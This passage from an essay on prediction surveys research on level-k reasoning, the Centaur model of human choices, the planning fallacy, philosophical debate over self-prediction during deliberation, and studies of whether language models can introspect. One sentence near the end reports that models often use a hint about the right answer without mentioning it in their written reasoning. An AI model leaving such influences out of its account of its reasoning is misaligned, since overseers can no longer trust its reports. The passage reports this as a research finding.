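which approaches 0 as k grows. The Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0.

In the first round the average guess was about 37, and many guesses were close to 33 or 22. The target was two thirds of the average, or about 25, so a player who stopped after two steps of reasoning, at 22, did well, while one who followed the argument all the way to 0 would have lost.

Economists call someone who takes k steps a "level-k" player. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all, a level-1 player gives the best response to level 0, and so on. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford tested this account in 2006 by having 88 people play 16 guessing games. 43 of the people made exactly the guesses that one type of player would make in at least seven of the games. Twenty of these were level 1, twelve were level 2, three were level 3, and the other eight played the equilibrium.

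Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed a game in which it is easier to count the steps. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, so asking for 19 takes one step, 18 takes two and 17 takes three. Of the 108 students who played, 74% asked for 17, 18 or 19. Since 30% asked for 18, a request for 17 earned an average of

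17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels,

which was more than any other request. A fourth step would have reduced this to 22.4.

Stopping after a few steps avoids the endless loop in which two programs each try to run the other. A level-2 player imagines a level-1 player, who imagines a level-0 player, who imagines nobody, so the calculation ends. But each player has to assume that the others reason fewer steps than she does. When two level-2 players meet in Nagel's game, both choose 22, and each wrongly expects the other to choose 33.

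People don't always stop after the same number of steps. Nagel's groups played four rounds, and their guesses fell towards 0 as they saw the earlier results. When the economist Richard Thaler ran the game in the *Financial Times* in 1997, the readers' average guess was about 19 and the winning number was 13. A player who had known this average could have won without thinking about how the other players reasoned. In real life, people often know how others behaved last time, which may be why they can manage with so few steps.

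### Models trained on human choices

A computer can learn from far more human choices than any person will see. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) further trained a language model on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicts a participant's next choice from a description of the experiment and the participant's choices so far.

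Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on people whose choices they had left out of its training data. It predicted those choices better than specialised psychological models in all but one of the experiments where they compared the two. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made was about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It also did better when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option to a task with two.

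In another test, Centaur predicted players' choices in simple economic games. It was right 64% of the time about human players, but only 35% of the time about an artificial player whose choices had matching statistics. People had shown the same pattern in the original study, which fits the idea that they predict others partly by using their own minds as a model.

Much of Centaur's success may come from predicting that people will repeat their previous choice. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) explains how the resulting accuracy can mislead. If someone plays one slot machine 50 times, then realises that another pays better and plays that one 50 times, a model that always predicts "the same as last time" is right about 98 of the last 99 choices. But it misses the switch, which is the only interesting choice, and it would never change machines if it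 played by itself.

When Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play a game of this kind, some of its simulated players never switched after the better machine became the worse one. They also tested Centaur on a task in which people explore unfamiliar options more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur explored much as people do in this task, but Namazova and colleagues found that the number of turns left did not affect its choices the way it affects people's.

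Other researchers removed information that a person would need. Hanbo Xie and Jian-Qiao Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat the specialised models without any description of the task, but did worse than them on some tasks when it couldn't see a participant's earlier choices. In one test in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for four tasks with an order always to answer "J". Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, although following the order would have made its predictions much worse. Its predictions were better with the original instructions, so it did use them to some extent.

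Researchers also disagree about whether Centaur explains anything. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mental mechanism. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly argues that matching people's answers is not enough to show that a system thinks as they do. A predictor can be useful without explaining anything, like the landlord's base rate, but it is then hard to know when its predictions will stop working.

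In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, some of whom had helped to build Centaur, tested whether it could at least help to find explanations. They had an automated system invent theories of how people choose between two products with several ratings, using only Centaur's simulated choices as data. They then checked the theories against ten experiments with real people. The best theory predicted the share of people who would choose each product with a typical error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 33 points for a well-known rule of thumb that decides by the most reliable rating on which the products differ.

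This was a favourable case for Centaur. Its training had included a similar task, and because each choice was independent of earlier ones, its tendency to rely on them could do little harm. Jagadish and colleagues recommend going back to human participants when an experiment differs too much from Centaur's training data, or when the competing theories make nearly the same predictions.

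## How well people and language models predict themselves

Steinhardt's first example in 2013 was that people seem able to predict their own future behaviour, despite Löb's theorem. But psychologists have found that people often misjudge what they will do, and that a stranger who knows only how most people behave can sometimes predict it better, even though people know their own plans and feelings and a stranger can only infer them.

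### Plans and deadlines

Many people expect their own project to go to plan even though they know most similar projects have run late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) reports five studies that tested it. In the first, 37 psychology students who were close to finishing their theses predicted, as accurately as they could, when they would hand them in. They also predicted when they would do so if everything went as badly as possible. Fewer than half finished by this worst-case date.

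| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% |
| Academic tasks planned for the coming week | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% |
| Other tasks planned for the coming week | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% |
| School projects planned for the next two weeks | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% |
| One-hour computer assignment | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29.3% |

The averages leave out tasks that people had still not finished when the researchers stopped checking, so they probably understate the delays.

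On average, the students were 74% certain that they would finish the week's academic tasks on time, but only about half that percentage did. Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that the study was about the accuracy of their predictions, but this did not make them less optimistic. The predictions were still informative. In the thesis study, students who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

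To find out how people make such predictions, Buehler and colleagues asked another group to think aloud. About 71% of their remarks described how the work would go, 3% mentioned possible problems and 7% referred to past experience. The participants could have used a simple base rate instead. In the study of weekly tasks, students with a deadline had 12.9 days on average, expected to finish in 5.9 and took 11.0, so they finished about two days before the deadline.

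Recalling past assignments was not enough to correct the error. Some of the students with the computer assignment first recalled that they usually finished such work about a day before it was due, but their predictions were still nearly as optimistic as everyone else's. Others were also asked to describe how they might finish this assignment at their usual time. They predicted 7.0 days on average and took 7.0, and 60% finished by their predicted time. The averages matched because overestimates balanced underestimates. Individual predictions were still typically off by just under two days, about as much as in the other groups.

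Strangers were no better at predicting when people would finish the same assignment. Another 123 students each read about one of the people doing it and predicted when that person would finish. They predicted 8.5 days on average, but the actual average was 6.8. Many had learned that the person usually finished just before deadlines, and they gave this too much weight. Their typical error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the people predicting their own times, though the difference could be due to chance.

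*Backward planning* reports that later researchers have found the same optimism in many personal, academic and work-related tasks. But Michael Roy and Nicholas Christenfeld reported in 2008 that people tend to overestimate how long very short tasks will take.

### Generosity, voting and good intentions

People can be better at predicting how kindly others will act than how kindly they will act themselves. In 2000 the psychologists Nicholas Epley and David Dunning published an experiment on a charity flower sale at Cornell University. Before the sale, 83% of the students they asked expected to buy at least one daffodil, and on average they thought 56% of their fellow students would. 43% bought one. In another experiment, people predicted that they would give $2.44 of a $5 payment to charity and that others would give $1.83. People who actually faced the choice gave $1.53.

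Epley and Dunning found that people were willing to use information about how others had behaved when they predicted their peers' behaviour, but not when they predicted their own. Grzyb and Dolinski's volunteers likewise applied Milgram's results to other people but not to themselves.

Some errors of self-prediction are unflattering. Todd Rogers and Masahiko Aida (2014) compared what 29,403 Americans had said in pre-election surveys with official records of who voted. Many who said they would vote did not, and many who said they would not vote did. These errors partly cancelled out, so the surveys predicted overall turnout better than they predicted who would vote. Past voting was a better predictor of whether someone would vote than their stated intention.

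When people's intentions change, their behaviour tends to change less. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments that had succeeded in strengthening people's intentions to do something. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another), while behaviour changed by only 0.36.

Simine Vazire (2010) asked what people know about themselves that others don't. She had 165 people rate their own traits, had their friends and strangers rate them too, and compared the ratings with how the people behaved in laboratory tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety and related traits, which are hard to see from outside. Friends were the best judges of traits related to intelligence, because vanity can distort how people see themselves on these traits. All three groups judged talkativeness and similar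 traits about equally well. A review by Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones (2010) supports part of this pattern. Across many studies, other people's ratings of someone's personality predicted success at work and in education better than the person's own ratings did.

### No sign of a contrary agent

None of these errors looks like a diagonal failure. If the thesis students had been contrary agents, those who predicted earlier dates would have finished later, and the correlation between predicted and actual dates would have been negative. It was strongly positive.

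The computer assignment experiment is a more direct test because Buehler and colleagues assigned students to groups at random. Students who had to imagine finishing at their usual time predicted later dates than the others, but the groups did not differ significantly in when they finished. A diagonal failure can occur only if the prediction affects the act, and the experiment detected no such effect.

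Bias explains why so many of the errors are in the same direction. The daffodil buyers, for instance, applied what they knew about human generosity to everyone except themselves. Missing information probably explains much of the rest. Removing the students' optimism did not reduce their typical error, and a student cannot know in September that her laptop will break in March.

### Resolving to act

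Predicting one's own behaviour sometimes changes it in a way that makes the prediction more accurate. In 1980 the psychologist Steven Sherman reported an experiment in which people predicted whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. Nearly half thought they would. When someone asked them to do it a few days later, 31% agreed, compared with 4% of people who had not made a prediction. People overestimated their willingness to help, but making the prediction seems to have increased it.

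It is not clear how general this effect is. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found that students who were asked whether they expected to vote in the 1984 American presidential election turned out at a higher rate. Jennifer Smith, Alan Gerber and Anton Orlich tried to reproduce this with a larger sample and reported in 2003 that they found no such effect.

A firm decision ties prediction more closely to action. Suppose Clara will do tonight whatever she resolves to do. Whether she resolves to go out or to stay in, she will be right if she predicts that she will do it. Her situation has two fixed points, and she can choose the one she prefers. The philosopher J. David Velleman called this "epistemic freedom" in 1989. Evidence alone cannot settle which prediction Clara should make, because either will be true if she adopts it.

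A program can use the same method. It would loop forever if it tried to predict itself by running a copy of itself, but it can choose an act, print the act's name and then perform it. This gives a correct prediction with hardly any computation. The limit on prediction does not rule this out, because the program only has to predict itself correctly and is not designed to do the opposite of what it predicts.

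This works only as long as the resolution lasts. In an example by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will never get round to writing it. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a blanket ban on treating such predictions about oneself as facts to plan around. It adds that standards for what a fully rational and strong-willed person would do keep some force even for people who fall short of them. On that view, the professor might be right to decline but still be open to criticism for being too lazy to write the review.

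People can also predict their own actions without deciding on them. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) describes a volunteer who lets neuroscientists control her thoughts through a chip in her brain. They tell her they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her belief that she will go is based on evidence, whereas an ordinary decision to walk would be based on her reasons for walking.

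### Whether deliberation rules out prediction

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that while an agent is deciding what to do, it should give no probabilities to the acts it is choosing between. Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. Other people may still give probabilities to the agent's choice, and Levi allowed the agent to give them to its own later choices. The claim resembles the logical obstacles in that a reasoner cannot do for itself what an outsider can do easily.

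The argument depends on measuring probabilities by bets. If someone would pay at most $7 for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, her probability for rain is 70%. *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz, 2002) reconstructs how Spohn applied this to a person's own acts. In one example, Clara can go out, which is worth 10 points to her, or stay in, which is worth 7. Someone offers her a bet that costs 10 points and pays 15 if she stays in. She should accept, because she would end up with 12 points by staying in. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds, but she should refuse it, because she would end up with only 9 points by staying in. Her answer depends on the net gain and not on the odds, so no betting rate measures her probability of staying in.

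Levi considered a bet on the better option. If a bet returns 10 points when Clara goes out, she gains by staking any amount below 10, because she can take the bet and go out. Her betting rate for going out is therefore 100%. If this is also her probability, she is certain that she will go out, and Levi thought she could no longer regard staying in as open to her. The same would happen in every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an option that was still available.

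Rabinowicz agreed that ordinary bets cannot measure Clara's probabilities, but he put the blame on the bets. Offering her points for staying in gives her a new reason to stay in, and so changes the probability that the offer was supposed to reveal. He therefore described an agreement that gives her no such reason. Clara undertakes either to buy or to sell a bet on going out, at a price C and with a payout S, and the other party will decide which. She has no idea which it will be. If P is her probability of going out, buying the bet is worth PS − C to her and selling it is worth C − PS. If she accepts only when neither possibility has a negative expected value, then

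PS − C ≥ 0 and C − PS ≥ 0, so P = C/S.

If the payout is 10 points and Clara thinks she is 70% likely to go out, she will accept a price of 7 and no other. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance about the other party's choice would be very rare. But the example shows that a probability for one's own act can have a definite connection with betting, even if nobody could measure it this way in practice.

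He also objected that Levi's bet is attractive only in combination with going out, and that Clara might hesitate to take it if she had any doubt about what she would do afterwards. Levi answered in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007) that someone who is choosing controls both the bet and the act, so that doubt does not arise. He also denied there that probabilities for one's own options are incoherent, but called them "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned", because an agent does not need them to work out which option is best.

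This claim is much weaker than the theorems. Turing's argument ends in a contradiction, whereas Levi accepts that Clara could assign a 70% probability to going out without contradicting herself.

Such probabilities may even be useful. Rabinowicz suggested that they help people decide how much time to spend on each option, since there is little point in studying one they will almost certainly reject. They also explain why some decisions are unstable. In the story "Death in Damascus", a man learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and that Death has already written down the city after predicting where the man will be. If the man is 90% likely to go to Aleppo and Death's predictions are reliable, Death will probably be waiting there. The man then leans towards staying in Damascus, which makes it more likely that Death will be waiting in Damascus. If his probability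 of going to Aleppo is a, his chance of survival is about 1 − a if he goes and about a if he stays. He is playing matching pennies against a predictor, and his inclination can settle only at 50%.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) points out that losing these probabilities would be strange. A diner might give a 50% chance to ordering red wine this evening. On Spohn and Levi's view, she no longer has this probability once she opens the wine list and starts to deliberate, although she has learned nothing that undermines it. She would also lose her probabilities for other events that she believes depend on her choice. Similarly, if a man believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq on holiday, he cannot have a probability for her worrying while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy.

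Huw Price defended the claim by arguing that a deliberating agent has no evidence about what she will choose. Hájek replied that she usually has better evidence than anyone else. She knows her past choices and can notice a slight leaning towards, say, red wine before anyone else could. He also rejected Levi's assumption that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Even an agent certain of this might not yet know which option is rational, and could deliberate to find out.

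Some of the disagreement comes from treating different claims as one. Vavova describes the disputed view as a claim about evidence, that it is irrational to take predictions of one's choice into account while making it. Someone can accept a version of that and still accept that probabilities for one's own choices exist. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes a reply of this kind, according to which "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but a decision theory can exclude it by keeping an act's probability out of the calculation of that act's value.

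Liu and Price defend a version of Levi's slogan by comparing deliberation with how people answer questions about their own minds. Someone who wonders whether she believes that it will rain usually thinks about the weather, not about herself. Similarly, when Clara wonders whether she will go out, she thinks about the reasons for going out. This seems a fair description of ordinary deliberation, but she can also notice that she has gone out on 40 of the last 50 Fridays.

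There is a better case for the weaker rule that an agent should not be certain of its choice in advance. In the example of the sentence J, an agent rejected the better option because it was already certain that it would reject it. Giving every option a nonzero probability is one way to avoid this.

### Language models that predict themselves

Steinhardt wanted to know why AI systems should differ from people in their ability to predict themselves. Researchers can now test this ability directly in language models. Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models how they would behave in imagined situations, such as what the second letter of their reply would be if asked to continue a certain phrase. They trained one model, M1, on correct answers to many such questions about itself, and a different model, M2, on the same facts about M1. If M1 had no special knowledge of itself,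 the two should have predicted M1's behaviour on new questions about equally well.

M1 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than the other model did. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B was right about itself 48.5% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a more capable model, was right about Llama 31.8% of the time. M1's predictions were also better calibrated. When Binder and colleagues changed M1's behaviour with further training, it still predicted itself accurately. But they could not get the same results on more complex tasks or on questions very different from the training questions.

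M1 may have succeeded without examining itself. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that a model could work out its reply and then read off the second letter. This is a form of simulation, and it would explain why the ability did not extend to complex tasks. A model writing an essay runs its network again for every word or part of a word, so it cannot complete this process before giving the first word of a prediction. It could write a draft first, but then it would be reporting what it had done.

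A second explanation is that M1 resembles itself more closely than M2 resembles it. Siyuan Song and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 21 language models. They asked each model which sentences were grammatical and compared its answers with the probabilities that it and the other models gave those sentences. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), they concluded that similarity between models explained how well the answers matched the probabilities, and that a model had no further advantage in matching its own. If so, a near-copy of M1 would predict M1 about as well as M1 does.

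People who predict others by imagining themselves in the others' place also rely on similarity. If similarity explains most of a model's advantage over outsiders, its advantage in predicting a successor would shrink as the successor's design became less like the model's own.

In another 2025 study, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song and colleagues examined a model's reports about its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Other researchers had found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and colleagues gave the same prompt and sentence to different models and asked them to judge the temperature. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that the first model was no more accurate than the other models. It also tended to report a low temperature when told to write a "factual" sentence, so it seems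 to have been guessing from the text, as the other models had to.

Other results suggest that models have some self-knowledge. Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to choose between products or holidays according to randomly selected weights on the options' features. The models could then report the weights fairly accurately, although the training had shown them only choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* calls this the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that learned to write insecure code from examples and then stated that its code was insecure, without any training in describing itself. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) focuses on models' arbitrary preferences and concludes that models have privileged access to them. These preferences make a good test because an outsider cannot use general knowledge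 to predict which of several equally good answers a particular model will pick.

Tests of whether models know when they are right have also given conflicting results. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were well calibrated about their own answers. But *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites later work in which a predictor trained on past answers from several models did about as well as one that used the model's internal activity. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* examines, a simple formula applied to the words of the question, before the model had processed them, matched the model's own performance.

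*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than other models predict them, and attributes this to each model's access to the concepts it has learned. It does not accept that the experiments show models are aware of how they process information. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, calls the overall evidence mixed and reports that models often use a hint about the right answer without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

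People do something similar. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row. The rightmost pair was by far the most popular, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Many praised the quality of the material instead.

Language models are easier to predict than people in one way, because anyone with a copy of a model can run it on the exact question of interest as often as they like. Nobody can repeat a student's final year to find out when she will hand in her thesis. Running a model 1,000 times will usually show how often it gives a certain answer to within about 3 percentage points, whether or not the model can predict its own answers. But the runs show only how that model responds to the questions tested, and they will usually miss very rare answers.
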